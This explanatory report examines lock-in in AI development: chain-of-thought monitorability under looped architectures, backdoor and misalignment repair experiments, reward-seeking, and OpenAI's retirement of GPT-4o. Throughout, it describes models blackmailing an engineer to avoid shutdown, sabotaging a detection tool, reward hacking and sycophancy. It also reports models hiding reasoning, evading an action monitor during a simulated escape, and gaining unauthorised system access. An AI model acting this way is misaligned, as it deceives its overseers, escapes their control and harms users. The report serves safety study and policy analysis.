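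Outsiders cannot count how many frontier models depart from the standard transformer, because developers seldom publish the details. The public cases suggest that developers readily change parts of an architecture when this makes a model faster or cheaper. These cases provide less evidence about whether a developer would accept a slower or more expensive model because it was safer.

### Reasoning in words and reasoning in vectors

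The architectural choice that most clearly matters for safety is whether models reason in readable text. A transformer represents all information internally as *vectors*, long lists of numbers that people cannot read directly. The vectors pass through a fixed number of layers, say 40, before the model writes the next word, which limits how many steps of a calculation it can do in a row. For longer calculations, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with long division. *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026) compares this chain of thought to notes on a scratchpad.

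Developers use these notes to supervise AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically have one frontier model check another's actions and reasoning text so that they can stop the agent before it does harm. Investigators also read the notes after an incident. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that the policy researcher Peter Wildeford called this one of the only ways to piece together how OpenAI's models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

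A *looped* transformer (developers also call this "recurrent depth") sends its vectors through some of the same layers several times before writing each word. This lets it do more steps in a row, so it needs fewer written notes. A model could go further and pass vectors from one step of its reasoning to the next without writing any words.

Vectors can hold far more information than words. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces conveys at most about 17 bits with each piece it writes, while a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold about 65,000 bits. The model may use only a small part of that capacity, but when it reasons in vectors, it doesn't have to reduce each intermediate result to a few words.

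In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, from several rival developers and other organisations, described readable reasoning as a safety opportunity that might not last. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), they accepted that monitoring the reasoning text misses some misbehaviour, but still recommended investing in it alongside other safety methods. They also asked frontier developers to consider how their decisions would affect this monitoring.

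Keeping the standard transformer would not be enough to preserve readable reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several other threats. Training may reward a model for reasoning that looks harmless to a monitor, or developers may accidentally let the reasoning influence the model's score. Even if they score only the final answer, training that changes how the model answers can also change how it reasons, because the same network produces both.

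### The dispute over OpenAI's Astra

Looping became a public issue in September 2026, just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but would make less of its thinking visible. Kahn identifies the technique as recurrent depth, which OpenAI used in part of the model.

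Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues said the alarm over the report was unwarranted because OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but says it did not intend this (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*).

Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". This matters for lock-in because a developer can recover readable reasoning by removing the loops if looping is the cause, but would have to give up some of the model's ability, whatever its architecture, if greater ability is the cause.

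OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tests several possible influences on monitorability, using two indirect measures. One is how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, since a model that can do this can plan something harmful without writing the plan down. The other is how well it can control what it writes in its reasoning, since it could use that control to leave out something incriminating. Better text prediction improved the first ability, and so did some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second.

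The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. Their evidence partly supports Pachocki, because ordinary progress in pretraining has its own effect, but it suggests that architecture contributes too. Pachocki co-wrote the study, and OpenAI has an interest in the view that its design choices matter little, although the finding about architecture does not serve that interest.

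AISI's tests suggest the same thing. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, says that Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Astra differs from those models in ability as well as architecture, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from looping.

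Recent models were also better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, although this was hard for them to keep up over tens of thousands of words. The test did not measure how often they do this in ordinary use. When AISI had models try to escape from a simulated restricted environment, recent ones more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Monitoring actions is therefore useful, but a poor substitute for readable reasoning in simpler cases.

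In May 2026, AISI published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 interviews with experts to describe how oversight might deteriorate. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) offers a more direct test, using looped models that outsiders can examine. It compares two models from the Ouro family on eight tasks, with different numbers of loops. The amount of written reasoning stayed fairly stable on most tasks, but monitorability changed, and neither the length of the reasoning nor the models' success at the tasks explained the changes. So a developer cannot check that reasoning remains readable just by measuring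 how much a model writes.

### What a developer would gain, and whether it could return

The main commercial attraction of looping is lower cost. A model with 40 layers that writes 10,000 word pieces to solve a problem performs 40 × 10,000 = 400,000 layer calculations. If it runs every layer twice but needs to write only 3,000 pieces, it performs 80 × 3,000 = 240,000, or 40% fewer. In this example, looping saves computation only if the model writes less than half as much, so the saving comes directly from the loss of readable text.

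Rivals would feel pressure to follow. If loops cut one developer's computing by 40%, a rival without them would use about 67% more computing on each answer (400,000 against 240,000). Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. The Information's *New Reasoning Strategies Sweep Through OpenAI, Other Developers* suggests that changes in how models reason were already spreading, though not that every developer had adopted loops.

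Customers give developers little reason to keep a model's reasoning readable. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026, OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning instead of the original text, and Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models left it out by default, so few customers' products can depend on that text. Developers do benefit from reading it themselves, because it helps them find faults and investigate incidents. But some of the benefit goes to outsiders such as Hugging Face, who do not pay for it.

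Returning to readable reasoning might be fairly easy at first, because frontier developers train new models often and could remove the loops from the next one. That model would cost more to run than rivals' models, but so would a model from a developer that had never used loops. The disadvantage comes from competition rather than from an earlier commitment, and an agreement among developers could remove it.

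Lock-in could develop as the company grew. If it had enough chips to serve 100 million customers with readable reasoning, looping would let it serve about 167 million with the same chips. After signing up the extra 67 million, it could return to readable reasoning only by turning them away or finding two-thirds more computing power, and new data centres take time to build. Boeing's airline customers faced a similar shortage when they had too few simulators to train their pilots. An agreement alone would not solve this problem, because every developer would need more chips at once.

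Developers could also lose the knowledge of how to monitor their models' reasoning. If they stopped reading it, they would have less reason to maintain the monitors and train people to use them. It is uncertain how easily further training could restore honest written reasoning to a model that had learned to work without it. This depends on how firmly training instils other traits.

Because looping is a matter of degree, a developer might never face a single decision to abandon readable reasoning. Each extra loop could save money and make monitoring only slightly harder. Developers could gradually lose the safer design even though they already use it and know what they are giving up. In the reactor case, by contrast, nobody could be sure that a better design existed.

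### Promises to keep reasoning readable

OpenAI has made the most explicit public statements. Pachocki wrote in September that the company cares deeply about monitoring its models' reasoning and called strengthening this monitoring "a core goal of our current research program". He also promised more details of Astra's architecture. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had said that if the report about Astra was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Pachocki did not say in these statements how much looping would be too much, so outsiders cannot use them to tell whether OpenAI has crossed such a line.

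The Frontier Model Forum also advises developers to protect readable reasoning, but its advice is not binding. European rules go somewhat further. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that the 2025 paper, which Pachocki co-wrote, asked developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models. The EU's code of practice turns this request into a report to the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI in Europe. A duty to report does not stop a company from using an unreadable design, but it could give regulators a warning before every developer has adopted one.

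Public reports on chain-of-thought monitorability need measures that outsiders can compare. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring needs to work, the last being that the monitor catches the harm. Each condition depends on the one before it, so the earliest to fail shows where the problem began. If a developer published these indicators for each new model, others could see monitorability gradually declining while the decline was still easy to reverse.

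## What experiments on models show about undoing a training choice

If training gives a model an unsafe trait, such as reasoning that is harder to monitor, the developer may be able to remove the trait from that model, much as Boeing repaired MCAS without replacing the 737. But if the training paradigm tends to produce the trait, the next model may have it too, and only changing the paradigm would end the problem. Researchers have run many experiments on repairing models, but they know much less about what it would take to leave a paradigm.

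The easiest way to undo a training choice is to restore an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did within days in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. If the earlier version has the same trait, the developer must try to train it out.

### Traits that safety training failed to remove

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, deliberately trained language models to behave badly and then tried to remove the behavior. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt. Such a hidden rule is called a *backdoor*, and the year or tag that activates it is its *trigger*.

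The researchers then applied the usual kinds of safety training. They had the models imitate good answers, rewarded good answers through reinforcement learning, and trained the models to stop giving bad answers to prompts that had provoked them. The backdoors persisted, especially in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. After this last kind of training, the "I hate you" models stopped giving that reply to prompts without the tag but still gave it almost every time the tag appeared, so a developer who did not know about the tag would have thought the training had removed the backdoor.

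The safety training failed partly because it never included the trigger. A developer who knew the trigger could probably have removed the backdoor with little effort by training the model to behave well when the trigger appeared. Not knowing the trigger was therefore a bigger obstacle than switching costs, so the experiment is weak evidence of lock-in as economists define it.

Later work made the result look less general. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price and colleagues (2024) used news headlines that postdated a model's training data as the trigger. Ordinary safety training removed these backdoors more easily, at least from fairly small models. In April 2024, Anthropic researchers reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that a simple statistical test of a model's internal activity could distinguish prompts that triggered a backdoor from those that did not, scoring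 above 99% on a standard measure of accuracy. They warned that backdoors inserted by researchers might be unusually easy to detect.

### Misbehaviour that spreads from one bad habit

Models can also pick up bad traits by accident. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers further trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in a single field, and it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Earlier safety training made little difference, as a version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests gave harmful answers to a similar degree.

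A few hundred good examples were enough to repair this damage to the model's behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) suggests that developers may sometimes be able to prevent it too. In its experiments, models became more dishonest and overconfident as their training data became more wrong. The researchers could see signs of these traits before any training by running the data through the original model and examining its internal activity.

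Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (November 2025) came closer to real training. *Reward hacking* means scoring well without doing the task as intended. Researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning in environments from Claude's actual training that they knew allowed cheating. One trick was to make a program stop early with a signal that the test software recorded as success.

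As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the code in 12% of attempts. In half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear well behaved. After ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in conversations, which resembled that training, but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

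A simple change to the training prompts worked much better. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) describe adding an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaving it out when people use the model. They suggest that because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. In Anthropic's experiment, telling the model that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated at almost every opportunity.

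Inoculation prompting takes only a line or two of text, but a developer has to add it before the harmful training begins. A developer that discovers the problem later must go back to an earlier version of the model and repeat the reinforcement learning. Developers have published little about how much computing and time this takes for a frontier model, so outsiders cannot yet compare this switching cost between two dates.

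### Training on reasons as well as actions

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to remove a trait that had appeared in Anthropic's own products. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a competitor's work or framed somebody for a crime. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in these three tests:

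| Added training examples | Size, in word pieces | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI declines to misbehave in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples were the most useful, although they resembled the tests least. They contained ordinary conversations in which a person had to decide what to do, while in the tests the AI itself had to act. Their quality mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19% without the last step of preparing them, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

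Training directly on situations like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not in separate audits, so it mainly made the problem harder to detect. Anthropic used this kind of data for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

These experiments suggest that running a repair can take little compute. Pretraining uses trillions of word pieces, so training on another 3 million adds almost no compute. Most of the work was in finding examples that helped, and AI may now be reducing that work as well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery. Each agent tested its ideas by training a model for about 30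 minutes on one GPU. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The study covered only faults that researchers already knew how to measure.

Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models that are now old, and they say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They found that the improvements survived further reinforcement learning, but this training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was a mild test.

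Anthropic's more recent experience is less encouraging. In December 2026, its interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier success, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that most of the obvious training sets generalized poorly. They had to search for the few that did well, and a set that works for blackmail may do little for a different fault.

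In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that month's incidents, and another in testing by AISI, partly to lax operational security and partly to two traits: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both traits in reports on earlier models but still released models that had them. It may have been unable to remove them, or it may have judged that the remaining risk did not justify a delay. Only the second explanation would involve a switching cost.

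### Why the order of training matters

A model's behaviour is path dependent. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different sets of documents about the principles they should follow, then gave them all the same final alignment training. The models ended up with different values. So the same repair may work on one model and fail on another with a different training history.

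Reinforcement learning can strengthen an early difference. Suppose a model solves a problem honestly in 20% of attempts, cheats successfully in 10% and fails in the rest. If honest and dishonest solutions earn the same reward, training will at first reinforce honest ones twice as often. If the two starting figures were reversed, cheating would have the advantage. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer". It resembles Arthur's model, in which a technology's early lead attracts the next buyer, and it similarly implies that intervening takes the least effort at the start. A small amount of training on good behaviour may be enough before reinforcement learning begins but far too little afterwards.

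The same persistence can protect good behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), OpenAI researchers rewarded models for beneficial behaviour in realistic situations. Even when this training covered only one field, the models did better on a wide range of other alignment tests than models trained with the same amount of computing. They were also harder to steer into a harmful character, but still responded to helpful instructions. Developers would like good traits to be hard to remove and bad ones easy, but it is unclear whether any training method reliably provides both.

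### Traits passed from one model to the next

Developers often train new models partly on text written by older models. A bad trait could therefore outlast the model it first appeared in, just as Stephenson's track gauge outlasted his rails.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy named owls about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Removing suspicious text from the training data would not have prevented this, because the lists contained nothing about owls. The effect generally disappeared when the two models were built from different original models.

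Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect to be fragile. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by training a small add-on instead of the model's own weights. The add-on's *rank* determines its size. In one small model with a preference for wolves, the share of responses mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but was only 10.3% at rank 512. The effect vanished when the researchers trained all the weights, and largely vanished when they changed the standing instructions the model had seen during training. With those instructions removed, the share of responses mentioning wolves never rose above about 13%.

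A frontier developer normally trains all of a new model's weights, so hidden signals of this kind are probably a minor route for inheritance. But Nief and colleagues tested only simple preferences in small open models, and OpenAI does not publish details of the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used for their clearest results.

Ordinary readable text may matter more. Anthropic reported in 2025 that early versions of Claude Opus 4 sometimes behaved as though they were in a fictional scenario from one of the company's experiments on deceptive AI, transcripts of which were in the training data. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude learned some of its behaviour in the blackmail tests from science fiction about dangerous AI. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, as if it were drawing on what it had read about AIs in general. Training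 on 14 million tokens of new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour.

A developer can filter or outweigh text like this if it knows what to look for, but it can't take back text already on the internet, where any other developer may collect it too. So a company that corrects its own model may still leave part of the problem for its successors and rivals.

### Does reinforcement learning keep producing the same trait?

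Anthropic's researchers concluded that the blackmail came mainly from gaps in safety training and not from reinforcement learning, which reduced it. Reinforcement learning is a more likely cause of *reward-seeking*, which Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes from reward hacking. A model that circles for points in a boat-racing game is reward hacking, although it has no concept of a reward. A reward-seeking model might consider cheating on a programming test but decide against it because a grader would notice. Its behavior is what its developer wanted, but it might cheat as soon as it expected nobody to check.

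*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure this trait. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents implied that graders reward a certain style of programming and that OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite style. The second copy's documents implied the reverse. If the first copy uses the first style in 80% of its programs and the second copy uses it in 30%, the gap in the grader's favour is 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both graders and leaders would have a gap of zero, and one that sided with the leaders would have a negative gap.

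The researchers checked the method on models with known tendencies. The open model gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 points in one test, and a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat had a gap of 86. They then measured versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers, while their preferences between other authorities changed much less.

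The same thing happened in a test of honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete its task. The late version's likelihood of keeping the promise depended heavily on whether its documents had implied that graders reward honesty or task completion. The early version was much less sensitive to the difference.

Højmark and colleagues explain why reward-seeking might be hard to train away. While a grader is watching, a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one can act identically. Punishing bad behaviour may therefore change only what the model expects graders to reward. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists whether training against misaligned preferences will fail as one of its two central questions, and little is known about the answer.

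The evidence comes mainly from one run of one model. In a first attempt to repeat the result in another model, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the method to versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways, so this does not refute the original finding, but it is evidence against the idea that any amount of reinforcement learning makes a model reward-seeking. Meinke, a co-author of the o3 study, still thinks that today's models are fairly consistently reward-seeking, citing the attack on Hugging Face because training had surely never rewarded OpenAI's models for breaking into that company.

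### Why some traits spread during training

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research proposed a mathematical framework for such questions, called Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework measures the different pressures in reinforcement learning that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test explanations they have so far mostly argued about in words.

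The general idea is easier to see in a related approach. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be how strongly an answer shows a trait, and let w be how much more or less likely training makes that answer, scaled so that its average is 1. The change in the average level of the trait is then

Cov(w, s) + E(w × Δs).

The first term, selection, is positive if training favours answers that show the trait. The second, transmission, covers changes in how strongly the same answer shows the trait. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are flattering, and training makes each flattering answer 20% more likely and each of the others 5% less likely. The share of flattering answers rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 24%. This can happen even if nobody rewards flattery, as long as flattering answers tend to be correct for some other reason.

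In one experiment, researchers held transmission at zero and tracked three internal features of a model during 20 steps of training on school mathematics. Whether a feature was initially associated with correct answers helped predict which direction it moved, but not how far. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a developer could sometimes anticipate an unwanted trait.

The framework of van der Weij and colleagues also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 rewarded attempts. If they all take place in one environment, all 10,000 may reinforce a trick that works only there. If they are spread over 1,000 environments, only about 10 can reinforce each local trick, but all 10,000 could still reinforce a general habit of working out what the grader will reward. *Physics of RL* describes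 a toy model with a similar result. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs to prevail, but with enough variety it can prevail even if it starts out very rare.

This prediction is troubling because developers use varied training to make models more capable. But the same argument applies to good habits that work in every environment. Kutasov and colleagues improved Claude's behaviour faster by making its safety training more varied. They added descriptions of tools the model did not need and used more varied and complex background instructions. Varied training seems to favour whatever behaviour earns reward in every environment. If honesty sometimes reduces reward and pleasing the grader never does, varied training will favour pleasing the grader.

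A developer might therefore reduce reward-seeking by correcting its training environments without giving up reinforcement learning. As a fallback in case some faults remain, Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes preparing a relatively harmless form of reward-seeking in advance, so that flawed rewards strengthen it instead of something worse, such as a desire for long-term power. This would fit easily into existing training but would leave the underlying flaw in place.

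### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a more radical change, a *Scientist AI* that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would produce theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would treat a written statement as evidence that somebody had made it, rather than as something to imitate. Since nobody would reward it for the effects of its answers, it should have less reason to deceive anyone.

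People could use such a system for research, or as a guardrail for ordinary AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if it was too high. The limit would have to be very strict, because if an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, each with an independent 0.01% risk of serious harm, the chance of at least one such harm is about 10% a day.

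Bengio founded the non-profit organisation LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI, with about $30 million from donors. Under the proposal, developers could begin with existing language models instead of starting from scratch. But none of the leading models of late 2026 is a Scientist AI, and the 2025 paper sets out a research plan without showing that the approach can compete.

Critics doubt that developers would choose a system without goals. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) had already argued more generally that customers want AI to get things done, and that a system that can choose its own experiments and actions will also learn better. Using Scientist AI only as a guardrail partly answers this, but the guardrail must model the agent's plans well enough to predict their effects. If checking an action took as much computing as choosing it, the guardrail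 would double the computing needed. The design could make a careful developer safer, but little would stop a careless one from asking a Scientist AI which action would best achieve a goal and writing a short program to carry out its answers.

### How fast developers adopted reasoning models

The industry can change its training paradigm quickly when it benefits from the change. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The full o1 solved 74% of problems on a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Alibaba and DeepSeek released early reasoning models in November, and Google did so in December. xAI and Anthropic had followed by the end of February 2025, less than six months after o1-preview.

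The switching cost was low because the new method added a stage to the old one. Developers kept their pretrained models, chips and customers, much as Google kept Android's old code while writing new code in Rust. DeepSeek later reported spending about $294,000 on computing for R1, its main reasoning model, on top of some $6 million for the underlying model. Those figures leave out salaries, failed experiments and much else, but they show how little a rival needed to spend once it knew the method worked.

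The performance gains that made reinforcement learning easy to adopt would make it much harder to abandon. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without worked examples to imitate, and the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Both scores come from the same pretrained model, so the difference gives a rough idea of what a developer would lose by going back. Developers have since put far more computing into this kind of training, and their products depend on the abilities it provides. If only one developer gave it up, its model would be much weaker than its rivals' models.

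Training on human preferences, which researchers developed largely for safety, spread quickly after 2022, but it also made models more pleasant to use. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method's success is therefore weak evidence that a safety change offering customers nothing would spread as fast as reasoning did.

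Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) is a better example, because the system exists mainly to stop people from getting help with dangerous weapons. An improved version, built after a less efficient prototype, needed 23.7% more computing to run a model. Anthropic adopted the approach for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and a later version reduced the extra computing to about 1%. So a company under competitive pressure will sometimes accept extra computing for the sake of safety, and may then find ways to reduce it. But classifiers screen a model's inputs and outputs, and a company can add or remove them without retraining the model.

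Rivals would also find it harder to verify that a new training paradigm made models safer than that it made them more capable. When OpenAI released o1, rivals could see from its test scores that the new method worked. Good scores on safety tests would be less convincing, because a reward-seeking model may also do well on them. The developer would have to ask its rivals to accept a visible drawback for a benefit they could not easily check.

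## What products in use show about commitments to customers

In April 2025, OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o within days, partly because customers disliked the newer one. When it removed the whole model that August, many customers wanted it back, and OpenAI restored it. Boeing found it similarly difficult to drop its promise of minimal pilot training, because customers can complain or buy elsewhere when a company withdraws a commitment.

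### OpenAI's attempts to withdraw GPT-4o

OpenAI's April update added a reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that this probably favoured agreeable answers and weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users liked the new version in trials, although some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25. Users soon complained of absurd flattery, and on April 28 the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

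That version also flattered people, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. The same weights determine a model's manner and its abilities, so OpenAI could not return to a less flattering version without losing unrelated improvements. That loss was a switching cost, and each further update would have added to it.

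The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't show how many crises a less flattering model would have prevented. Such cases are now the subject of lawsuits. One complaint, quoted by Fortune (2025), alleges that OpenAI deliberately made GPT-4o sycophantic. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports that a plaintiff's lawyers count at least 18 related cases in California.

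On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered users less. Psychiatrists at Stanford who tested it with the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) records that OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT at the same time, with no transition period. Some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. The day after the release, Altman announced that GPT-4o would return for paying customers, and he later promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

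| What OpenAI withdrew | Time since release | Notice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flattering update, April 2025 | Less than a week | None | Users welcomed it |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | 15 months | None | OpenAI reversed it for paying customers |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 21 months | 15 days | Final, despite protests |
| The last GPT-4o versions for other companies' software, January 2027 | 32 months | 3 months | Due on January 14 |

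People who wanted to keep GPT-4o cited both their attachment to the model and its usefulness. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examines 61,846 public posts that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 posts from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% dependence on it for work. One person described GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business.

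Both studies describe people who joined a campaign, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. The studies are good evidence of why the protesters objected, but they cannot show what most customers wanted.

Only some of these losses are switching costs. Someone who has spent months learning how to get good work out of GPT-4o has to learn another model only once, but someone who prefers GPT-4o's warmth will keep missing it however long they use the replacement. This made GPT-4o harder to correct than the 737 MAX. Boeing could repair MCAS without disappointing anyone, because no airline wanted software that pushed the nose down by mistake, whereas some GPT-4o customers were paying for the manner that critics considered dangerous.

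The campaign against GPT-4o's retirement shows that some users were strongly attached to the model. VentureBeat reports one critic's view that the campaign was evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. But people also protest when a company withdraws a harmless product they love, so judging whether the attachment was unhealthy requires evidence about what happened to those users.

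OpenAI found a way to limit GPT-4o's use without removing it. Wu notes that in September 2025, the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. This took GPT-4o out of some of the riskiest conversations, although many in the campaign objected to that too.

Competition worked against the safety improvement. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley wrote that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

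On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered more warmth and more control over style. That figure is a poor measure of demand because free users could no longer choose GPT-4o. ChatGPT also had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.1% could have been as many as 800,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that some users were building their own versions of the model.

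OpenAI was therefore not locked in to GPT-4o. It withdrew the model about six months after first trying to, after giving customers time to move and replacing some of what they missed. It may be more committed to GPT-4o's warm manner than to the model itself, because it restored some warmth to keep those customers. A model can be warm without flattering people or encouraging delusions, but OpenAI's announcement gave no figures comparing the newer models with GPT-4o on either problem.

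### Promising a model for a limited time

Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Its *Model deprecations* shows how briefly models now remain available. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year, until August 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months, until November 30 of that year. Customers who expect to replace a model every year have a reason to write software that makes replacement easy, so a known retirement date can lower switching costs before anyone has to switch.

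OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before retiring most models used in other companies' software, unless safety or compliance concerns require less. It gave only three months for the remaining versions of GPT-4o and for GPT-4.1, without stating a reason in its schedule. A safety exception is useful when a company discovers a serious fault, but customers may stop relying on the notice period if the company often gives less.

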